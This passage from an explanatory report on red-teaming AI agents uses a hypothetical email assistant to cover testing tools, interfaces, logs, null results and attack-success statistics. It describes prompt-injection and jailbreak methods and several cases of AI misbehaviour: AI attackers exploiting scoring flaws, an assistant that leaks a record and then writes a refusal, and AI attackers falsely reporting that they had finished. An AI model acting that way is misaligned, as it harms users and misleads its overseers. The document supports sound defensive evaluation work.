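GPT-Red's abilities largely reflect its training. On ten new data-theft tasks, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept succeeding on harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so its failure to find anything in one of these areas would be weaker evidence of safety than its failure to find a prompt injection.

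OpenAI's attackers also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one exercise, the target had instructions to avoid emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so people need to read a sample of the successes before trusting the total.

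GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate is only limited evidence about attackers who work differently. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest, once the researchers had corrected one scoring error, but the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### Choosing a tool for the email assistant

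CSET ends its survey with a list of questions for teams that are choosing a tool. They cover access to the system, the behavior and data to test, the testers' skills, the results the team needs, and how well someone maintains the software. For the email company, the most important answers might be:

| Question | Outside attacker | Careless employee |
|---|---|---|
| What must the tool be able to reach? | The inbox, the company files and the outgoing mail | The same, plus the window where employees type requests |
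| Whom must it imitate? | Someone who can only send emails | Someone who makes an ordinary request once |
| Should the inputs change during the test? | Yes, because he can revise his emails | No, but there must be a large number of them |
| What data does it need? | Malicious emails and invented customer records | Realistic requests, similar names and invented files |
| Who has to be able to use it? | Security testers and a programmer | A programmer, and office staff who can write requests |
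| What must it record? | Every email and tool call, and what each safeguard did | The same, plus who was allowed to receive each file |

If the company has a programmer, a harness such as Inspect suits both tests. PyRIT's attacker model could write and revise the outsider's emails, with the turn limit raised to 20. CSET's question about privacy also applies, because an AI attacker or judge that runs on an outside service will receive whatever the testers send it. Using invented customers avoids most of this problem, but the standing instructions and filter rules may still be confidential. Whether the testers need a graphical window, a command line or a programming library depends on who can do the work.

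A busy company could easily choose a default garak scan of the bare model instead. The software is free, needs little setup, and has probes for prompt injection and data exfiltration (smuggling data out). The exfiltration probe that Derczynski and colleagues describe tests whether a model will covertly send a conversation to an outside server. No test of the bare model can detect the threat that worries the company most, a customer list leaving as an ordinary email, even though the probes sound as if they cover it.

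The scan might show that the model resisted 98% of several thousand prompts, and the company could decide to launch on that basis. The company still wouldn't know whether the assistant obeys a malicious email in a full inbox, or whether the outgoing filter catches the list. The test would also leave out the careless employee entirely, because he doesn't attack anything.

A programmer could bring garak much closer to the threat model by connecting it to the whole assistant, adding malicious emails as probes, and writing a detector that checks the mail server. But the company would then be using garak as a harness and would lose most of the convenience it chose garak for. If the company has no programmer, a tester will probably learn more about this threat by sending 20 malicious emails by hand to the real assistant than by running a default scan.

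## Interfaces and logs: what testers can do and what they can see

Even a tester who sends 20 malicious emails by hand needs an interface for sending them and reading the results. The interface affects who can test and which actions are easy. A lawyer can fill in a form with a box for the email but may struggle with a command prompt. The interface also determines what evidence the tester sees. If it displays only the assistant's final reply, the tester can't tell that the assistant opened the customer list before declining to share it.

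In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defense against prompt injection, seven experts used menus to pick a task for the assistant and a goal for the attacker, then wrote the hidden instructions. After each attempt, they could read the assistant's reply and the name and details of every tool call. An expert who saw that the assistant had called the right tool with the wrong account number would know that the attack had nearly worked, and what to change. In 144 hours, the seven submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 succeeded against at least one model. All seven had the tool-call record, so these figures don't measure how much it helped.

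### OpenAI's three routes

Ahmad and colleagues describe three interfaces that OpenAI has given to outside testers. With an API (application programming interface), the tester's own program sends requests directly to the model. Other testers work in the product itself, as a customer would. OpenAI has also used special feedback platforms, which can display several answers to one prompt side by side and ask the tester set questions about them. The failures in the last two rows of this table are illustrations, not OpenAI's findings:

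| | Direct API | The product | Feedback platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Programming | Ordinary use of the product | Filling in a form |
| Closeness to real use | Low, if the product adds its own filters and tools | High | Low |
| Structure of the data | Whatever the tester's program records | Loose conversations and notes | The same questions answered for every prompt |
| A failure it helps to find | One that happens once in 500 identical requests | One that arises in the middle of an ordinary conversation | A model that refuses three times and complies the fourth |
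| A failure it can hide | One caused by a product feature, such as memory | A rare one, because people type slowly | One that takes several turns, if the form accepts a single prompt |

Showing testers several answers side by side helps them catch occasional failures. If a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, a tester who sees one answer has a 20% chance of seeing it comply, and one who sees four has a 59% chance.

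A form that accepts only one prompt would exclude most of what some red teams do. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model, averaging 16.4 turns each. The organizers encouraged 10 to 15 turns, so the average doesn't measure how many turns a failure required.

Ahmad and colleagues observe that a chat window encourages testers to explore, while a data-labeling screen directs them to specific tasks and produces tidier data. An exercise can use more than one interface. The email company could give the ordinary product to testers doing open-ended work, and give those doing structured work a form with fields for the attacker's email and the employee's request.

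### Windows, command lines and libraries

CSET compares interfaces by how accessible they are and how much control they give the tester. A graphical interface, with windows and buttons, suits people without technical training who run small tests. The email company's sales staff could use one to test the assistant, and they would notice if it picked the wrong Anna because they know both Annas. But graphical tools can be rigid and awkward for large amounts of data. If the screen has no field for calendar invitations, testers using it won't discover that the assistant follows instructions hidden in them.

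A command-line tool, which the tester runs by typing instructions, can work through thousands of cases quickly, so it might catch a leak that happens once in 2,000 requests. CSET considers such tools poorly suited to back-and-forth testing, so they may miss an attack that works only when someone reads the assistant's reply and adjusts the next email. The plain text on the screen also becomes hard to follow after a few dozen queries, and the tester can overlook a strange reply.

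A library is a set of ready-made functions that programmers build into their own code. With a library, the email company could check every attachment on its mail server for invented customers, which a ready-made tool might not do. But the team's code might discard something important. If it saves only the final reply, the testers won't see that the assistant tried to send the list and the filter stopped it. CSET points out that a team with programmers can also use a library to build its own graphical interface, organized around its threat model. For the email company, this could be a page where office staff write requests and see who received each file.

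### Studies of testers and their tools

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest measurement of how an interface affects human testers. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, they hired contractors to attack a classifier meant to flag any story passage in which a character got hurt. The contractors had to write a passage that contained an injury but received a very low score from the classifier. Some of the time they had a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it.

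| Classifier | Average time per success without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on earlier attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In an eight-hour day, a contractor attacking the original classifier would find about 24 failures without the tool and 37 with it. The table also shows how a difference in interface can distort a comparison between classifiers. The extra training at least doubled the time needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. But a team that tested the original classifier without the tool and the retrained one with it would have measured 20 and 26 minutes per failure, and might have concluded that the training had achieved little.

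The experiment was small and involved a text classifier, not a chatbot or an agent. The highlighting relied on the classifier's internal calculations, so some of the gain came from access that an outside attacker wouldn't have. A tool that suggests replacement words may also lead people to replace words when another approach would reveal a different weakness.

Side-by-side displays may help testers notice problems, but the evidence is not conclusive. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students looked for harmful bias in an image generator. They spent 82.6% of their auditing time on a page for comparing the results of two prompts, and 74% of their 164 reports involved a comparison. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until he compared them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Several others noticed harms only when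 they scrolled back through their history. All the students had the comparison page, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have found without it.

The students who looked at more worked examples also reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted close variations on the examples. Of their 205 tags for affected groups, 69% were for race or gender. An interface that helps people get started may therefore also narrow what they look for.

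In *Seeing Twice* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 15 volunteers first saw eight images from one generator and then 32 from four. One volunteer asked for an intern working in Pittsburgh and at first noted only that all the workers were outdoors. With the larger set, she noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes and lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. Another volunteer said they were less likely to look at individual images when there were so many, which is a real drawback if the failure is a detail in one picture. Everyone saw the single generator's images first, so the volunteers may have noticed more just because they had more images and a second look.

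*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that rewrites attacks from the point of view of a character the tester invents. Eleven practitioners worked by hand for 10 minutes, used a menu of risks and attack styles for 10, and then used the character tool for 30. Because the order was fixed and the times were unequal, the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of practice and extra time. Participants who edited the tool's suggestions more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer. This is weak evidence with only 11 people, and testers may edit more when they sense that an attack is close to working. The paper also counts no successes for one participant whose successful jailbreak it describes elsewhere.

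According to the interviews, participants who wrote characters in the first person were more reluctant to push toward harmful content than those who wrote about someone else. Whether a form asks "Who are you?" or "Who is the attacker?" might therefore affect how hard people try.

Another study, *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), recruited 18 experienced red-teamers at Apple to try a tool for expanding sets of test prompts. The study examined whether the tool was useful to them, not whether they found more failures. Interfaces very plausibly shape what testers find, but this belief rests mostly on the reasoning of practitioners such as CSET and OpenAI, supported by Ziegler and colleagues' timings.

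Researchers could run better experiments by randomly assigning human testers to a chat window or a form and giving everyone the same target, goals and time. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses a similar design to test AI agents, keeping the task, model and injected faults the same and changing only the interface to the agent's tools.

### When an agent builds the tests

Some newer tools are meant to give testers the control of a library without the programming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an AI agent that takes the tester's explanation of what to test and chooses from more than 45 types of attack, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods. The agent then writes a program, runs it, collects the results and uploads a report. The tester can reply with an instruction such as "try a different attack", and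 the agent keeps track of what it has already done.

In their case study, the researchers had the agent attack Llama Scout, a model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The researchers report a success rate of 85% and claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours.

The case study is good evidence that an agent can assemble and run a large test from a short description, but weaker evidence that this saves weeks. The researchers measured the three hours, but the weeks come from their account of how people usually work, and they estimate that a comprehensive test with their agent would take days. They acknowledge that they didn't formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. All three researchers also work for Dreadnode and have a commercial interest in the result, since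 testers need the company's platform to use the agent.

The 85% headline rate matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The results table labels 401 of those attacks as jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Only 421 attacks were full or partial successes, so at least 152 findings must be attacks labeled as refusals. The table also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, with scores from 0.3 to 0.5, so the 85% probably includes refusals that the judge scored in that range. The judge was the same AI model that wrote the attacks, so a misunderstanding of a goal could have affected both the attacks and the scores.

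A tester who uses such an agent no longer sees the attacks it rejected, or the reasons for its settings, unless she looks for them. She also misses strange replies that she would probably notice if she were typing the attacks by hand. She can inspect the agent's programs, and the platform records every trial, but reading all the trials at one minute each would take about 129 hours, which few people would spend on a three-hour test.

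The instructions a tester gives an AI attacker are also part of the test. Feffer and colleagues found that short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium-length ones. They argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without knowing the instructions used. If the email company types only "see whether the assistant leaks customer data", the AI attacker might use the employee's chat window, which the outsider in the threat model can't reach. The company should specify that the attacker can only send emails, and save the exact wording with the results.

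### What a log has to hold

A log is the full record of a test run. CSET distinguishes a query log, which lists each prompt with its response, from a debugging log, which can add timing and other technical details. For a chatbot, the two together may be enough. Ahmad and colleagues warn that records will have to become richer as models hold longer conversations and call other tools. The email assistant acts through its tools, so its log needs more:

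| What to record | For the email assistant | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The attacker's email, the employee's request and the standing instructions | Nobody could repeat the attack |
| Outputs | Every reply, including any that a filter blocked | The filter's work could look like the model's caution |
| Tool calls | Which tool, with what details, when, and what came back | A leak through the sending tool would be invisible |
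| Settings | Model version, safeguards, limit on attempts and the judge's instructions | The team might compare two different tests |
| Errors | Timeouts, failed connections and crashes | A broken test could count as a successful defense |

The judge's verdict belongs in the log as well, together with any later correction and the reason for it.

A summary number such as an attack success rate is much easier to use than a log, and it lets a manager compare this month's assistant with last month's. But it merges very different events, and CSET warns that a reader who has only the number can't check it. Relying on the number alone is especially risky when an AI judge produced the verdicts.

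### Three runs marked "refused"

Suppose the email company's software reads the assistant's final reply and marks a run as "refused" if the assistant declines to help. Three runs with the same malicious email could then look identical in the summary:

| Entry in the log | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the attacker's email | Succeeded | Failed: no connection to the inbox | Succeeded |
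| Looking up the customer record | Not attempted | Not attempted | Succeeded |
| Sending an email | Not attempted | Not attempted | Sent to the attacker's address |
| Final reply | Declines to follow the email's instructions | Apologizes that it can't help | Declines to share customer data |
| Result in the summary | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| What happened | The assistant resisted the attack | The attack never reached the assistant | The assistant leaked the record |

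In the third run, the assistant wrote a responsible-sounding reply only after it had sent the record. If the company ran 50 such tests and the summary marked all of them as refused, the reported attack success rate would be 0%. If the logs showed that 8 runs had failed connections and 3 of the 42 valid runs had leaks, the rate would be about 7%.

Even a detailed log of the assistant's actions can be ambiguous. *Callability Is Not Operability* points out that different events can look the same through a tool's interface. If the sending tool reports a timeout, the email may never have left, or it may have arrived while the confirmation got lost. The assistant's log would be the same in both cases. The company can tell which happened only by checking its closed mail server, so it should keep the server's records alongside the assistant's and synchronize their clocks.

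### Searching logs nobody has time to read

Logs go unread mainly because of their length. If the red team sends 20 emails for each of 50 goals, it makes 1,000 attempts, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes each. Most entries are also repetitive, so a tired reader can easily miss the one that matters. CSET warns that the amount of information in a log can overwhelm the people who must act on it, and sees a large opportunity for generative AI to help process that information.

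A simple search program works well when the team knows exactly what to look for. It can search the whole log in seconds and list every message that reached the attacker's address, every timeout, and every run in which the assistant never opened the malicious email. But a search for customers' names can miss a list that was translated or put in an image, and the team could mistake an empty result for proof that nothing leaked.

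An AI model can look for less predictable problems, such as an assistant that gives an employee a false reason for what it did, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attempts contain a leak, and that the model flags 80% of the leaks and 5% of everything else. The team would have about 58 attempts to read instead of 1,000, and 8 of them would contain leaks. The other 2 leaks would be among the 942 unflagged attempts. If the team read a random 100 of those, it would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them. A sample like this can show that the model often misses something, but it is a poor way to find a rare leak.

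Human reviewers also need a way to correct recorded results. On Dreadnode's platform, a reviewer can relabel a result as jailbreak, partial, refusal or error and note the reason, and the platform then recalculates the totals. The email company could label the failed connection in run 2 an error, which would remove it from the success rate instead of counting it as a refusal.

An AI model that reads the email company's logs will also read the attacker's emails, including their hidden instructions. One of those instructions could lead it to report that a run was harmless. The company should therefore prevent the model from sending messages or changing files, and check its verdicts against the mail server's records.

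## When the red team finds nothing

Suppose the email company's red team sends the assistant 300 malicious emails, checks the logs and the mail server, and finds no leak. A test that finds no failure has a null result. Even a leaky assistant could produce one if the team reused old attacks that most models now resist, made too few attempts, had less skill than the attacker in the threat model, or relied on faulty software, or if the model recognized the test. The null result therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is safe, though the sales director will probably think it does.

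The company has to work out which of these explanations could apply, because the remedies differ. Sending 3,000 emails instead of 300 won't help if they are all out of date, and writing better emails won't help if the software fails to deliver them.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

An adaptive attacker studies the target and changes the attack until it works, whereas a fixed attack is the same for every system. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 when the agency was called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much difference adapting the attack makes. Staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich, in which an agent works on an ordinary task and comes across hidden instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's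 own attacks.

In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workplace tasks and measured them on the rest, so the attacks couldn't depend on the details of one task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, which the testers hadn't designed them for.

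The model and the environment were the same in both tests, so the increase came from the attacks. A small test with only the old attacks could easily have found nothing. At a success rate of 11%, ten independent tries all fail about 31% of the time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar with 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defense, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The researchers picked whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defense and allowed themselves a lot of computing power. Their results therefore show what a determined attacker can do, and the email company's fraud gang might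 succeed much less often.

Later work found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with one small model, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

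*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on every model, but that adapted attacks regained some success against most of the defenses that had stopped the fixed ones. CaMeL and ROPE were exceptions. Both track where information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as the restrictions are correct. A null result is more convincing when the defense's design explains why the attacks failed. *AutoDojo* also found that defenses which stopped the fixed attacks often made the agent much less useful. An email assistant that ignored every email would never leak anything, so the red team should check that the assistant still does its ordinary work.

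### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose each malicious email has the same chance p of succeeding, and the result of one email doesn't affect the next. One email fails with probability 1 − p, and K emails all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success in K tries is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A red team that has seen n attempts fail in a row wants to know how large p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, meaning that if p were any higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

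For the email company's 300 clean tries, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 500 emails has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^500). The same calculation for other numbers of clean tries gives:

| Clean tries | Highest p the test leaves open | Chance of a success in 20 emails at that p | In 500 emails |
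|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 78% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 10% |

Rates this low do occur with real models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 0.5% success rate, a team making 100 independent attempts would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real outsider would probably succeed less often per attempt. But Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may read thousands of outside items aday, so even a low rate matters.

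The last row of the table corresponds to a real null result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups with an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter could recognize the few secrets in that test. Recognizing thousands of customer records, possibly translated or inside a spreadsheet, is harder.

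### What the 3/n rule assumes

The bound applies only to the mix of attacks the team tried. If all 300 emails were plain text, it doesn't cover instructions hidden in calendar invitations. It is also valid only if the judge catches every success and the assistant doesn't change during the test.

The tries have to be independent as well. Suppose the team wrote ten emails and sent each one 30 times. It would have good evidence about those ten emails but only ten examples of what an attacker might write. If the team had picked the ten at random from all the emails an attacker might send, up to 26% of such emails could still work. (With so few examples, 3/n is a rough approximation, so this figure comes from solving the equation exactly.)

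Real attacks can depart far from the formula, as CAISI's results show. Staff chose five harmful tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's login code, and found an average success rate of 57% for a single try. When they made 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every try had a 57% chance of success, two tries would have been enough to reach 80%, and 25 would have made success practically certain. Some tasks probably worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repeating them added less than the formula predicts. The company should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of data it wants to protect. If only 60 of the 300 emails sought the product plans, the bound for the plans is 5%, not 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that a success rate based on repeated tries measures something different from a one-try rate, so comparing the two can be misleading.

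An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an AI attacker that saw the results of its earlier queries succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries. If the company tests a series of unrelated emails and none succeeds, it could therefore underestimate the risk from a spy who reads each reply and revises his next message.

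### Attackers weaker than the threat model

The clearest evidence about attacker strength comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on one task while an attacker tries to make it perform an unrelated action. For example, an agent booking a tutor might be tricked into recording someone's blood pressure. Sixteen AI agents shared notes and worked together on each attack until one of them succeeded or they reached their shared limit of 320 queries to the target.

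When the target was Gemini 4 Argon, the result depended on which model played the attacker:

| Attacking model | Queries allowed | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% with each |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A red team with only the three Flash models would have reported a null result, though another table in the paper gives 99.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the result may not have been exactly null. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3%, but the stronger attacker broke 13% with the same number of queries. The 3% bound is correct, but only for attackers like the ones tested.

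More queries also helped the strongest attacker, which broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within the full budget of 320. If every query had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 26 by the end. This suggests that the agents were learning as they went, although with 100 scenarios the difference could partly be chance.

What an attacker knows about the target can matter as much as the attacker's skill. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read Argon's written reasoning. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar effect with a defense called MELON. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

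Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the extra defenses Google places around them, and the attackers' goals were harmless. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to steal customer data. The percentages therefore don't predict how often the email assistant would leak data, but they show that a perfect score can depend on who is attacking.

Human attackers can also find what programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and human red-teamers succeeded in all of them. But a case counted as a human success if anyone in a contest with more than 500 participants broke it. One hired tester shouldn't expect to match that, and AI attackers have improved since 2025.

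A team can also weaken its own test by practicing on an easy target. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the contest on other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the others 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests partly because many models now resist the well-known fixed attacks. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, had held it several more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

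### The same attacker on a different day

An attacker capable of breaking into a system can still fail on a given attempt by chance. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four AI models attack the same test server 100 times each. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a flawed web shop, an easily guessed password, and a file store open to anyone. The instructions and the attack software stayed the same.

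| Attacking model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Runs that exploited none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 21 |

A company that ran the qwen model once against a server with three known vulnerabilities would have had a 21% chance of finding none of them. In 52 runs, this model reported that it had finished before it had exploited everything, so an AI attacker's report that it has finished is poor evidence that nothing is left. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in its 100 runs, so repeating a run would rarely have tested the same things in the same order.

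Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. According to a survey he cites, earlier studies usually reported one to ten. Thirty runs will detect a large difference, such as 75% against 35%, about 80% of the time. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points either way, and Erdem suggests closer to 100 runs for medium differences. His study used one target and fairly old, mostly small models, so its success rates are weak evidence about current attackers.

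Thirty runs is a minimum for measuring attacks that often work, but far too few to show that a failure is rare. By the rule of three, an attack that fails in all 30 runs could still have a success rate as high as 10%, at 95% confidence.

### Faults that look like good defenses

A software fault also affects Erdem's figures for Claude. In those runs, 91 of 1,135 requests to the model returned an error because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The testing software recorded each error as a refusal, and these errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs. An earlier draft reported that Claude had refused 42% of the time and presented this as a safety behavior. When Erdem rechecked the logs, he found that all 91 "refusals" were the same server error and that none of the four models had persistently refused. The errors had arrived in about half a second, while real answers took at least two seconds.

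Claude was the attacker in this study, so the fault made the attacker look more cautious and the server look harder to break into than they were. During the public contest, the number of successful attacks on one model, SecAlign 70B, stopped rising for a while. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the plateau, in a footnote, to temporary problems with access to the model. Without that footnote, a reader of the graph could have concluded that the contestants had run out of ideas.

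Established software can have faults too. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before their experiment, partly by fixing bugs in its standard scenarios. Leaving failed runs out of the count also loosens the bound. If 60 of the email company's 300 tries had ended in connection errors, the bound would be 3/240, or 1.25%.

### Making a null result informative

The company can test how well its red team finds weaknesses by planting some. Someone outside the team adds ten to the test copy, such as a filter rule that skips spreadsheets, without telling the testers. Suppose the company had put the chance of a serious real weakness at 30%. If the team finds no real weakness, that chance falls to about 8% if it found eight of the ten planted ones, but only to 23% if it found three.

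This calculation assumes that real weaknesses are as hard to find as planted ones. Real ones are probably harder to find, since somebody at the company thought of the planted ones. Also, with only ten planted weaknesses, a team that finds eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The company has to remove every planted weakness before launch.

A system known to be vulnerable serves as a positive control, a case in which the test should find something. The email company could send the same 300 emails, through the same software, to a copy of the assistant with an older model and no filter. If nothing leaks there either, the problem is probably in the emails or the software.

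Passing this check doesn't prove that the attacker is strong enough. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 83 of 100 scenarios when it attacked another copy of itself, so the software and the attacks worked. The same attacker broke no scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, although a stronger attacker could. A control should therefore include at least one target that is difficult but known to be breakable.

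The team also has to report how much effort it put in, because "we found nothing" could describe an afternoon of testing or six months of it. For the email company, a useful report would give the number of valid tries, the number of different emails among them, the testers' experience and hours, what the testers knew about the filter, and whether they could revise an email after it failed.

Finally, the team should decide before it starts testing when it will stop, because otherwise it may stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1%. A series of 300 tries then has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that no try succeeds. If the company responds to each leak with a small change that doesn't fix the problem and then begins a new series, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean series in ten. Reporting only that series would be misleading,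 so the team has to keep the results of all ten.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a plan of this kind for testing defenses that monitor an agent's actions. It specifies the targets, the attacker's knowledge and the measurements, and explains how to interpret a near-zero or a high success rate. The email company could base its number of tries on the threat model, which allows the outsider 20 emails per goal. His chance of success stays below 5% only if p is below about 0.26%, and the team would need about 1,170 clean tries at that goal to support the claim that it is. If the attacker could send 500 emails, the team would need about 29,000 clean tries.

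## Scoring attacks and comparing success rates

The red team calculates an attack success rate from its transcripts of attacks on the email assistant. A judge marks each attempt, and a counting rule combines the attempts at each goal, for example by counting a goal as reached if any of 20 emails worked. A different judge, counting rule or set of goals can change the rate even if the assistant stays the same.

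Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rate as an estimate. The red team has tested 50 goals, but the company wants to know how likely attacks are to succeed across its whole threat model, which they write as (s, D, C). Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. Setting the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug against the share who survive three years on the old one is not a fair comparison, however large the trial. Published comparisons of jailbreaks often make this kind of mistake.

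### One try or the best of many

Suppose the red team tries four malicious emails on each of five goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | Leak | No | No | No | No |
| Email B | No | Leak | Leak | No | No |
| Email C | No | No | Leak | No | No |
| Email D | No | No | No | No | Leak |

Five of the 20 attempts (25%) caused a leak. The best single email, B, reached two of the five goals (40%). Four of the five goals (80%) had at least one email that worked. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as attack success rates. Some use "Top-1" for the best single email's rate, while others use it for the share of goals that at least one email reached.

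Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model. Huang's own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses words. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a program-optimized string of characters to the request. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%.

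But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, by the repeated-attempt formula. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things and don't show which method is better. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using intermediate strings its program had produced.

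To measure the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the experiment again with 49 responses to each request at every setting. At nearly every setting, about 20% of single responses succeeded. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries was higher, and it rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try. But more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

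The researchers then checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time with one try each. The best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

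The 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, because the rerun used a different judge and a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried. The result is still a good reason to doubt any jailbreak whose inventors haven't compared it with the same number of plain requests.

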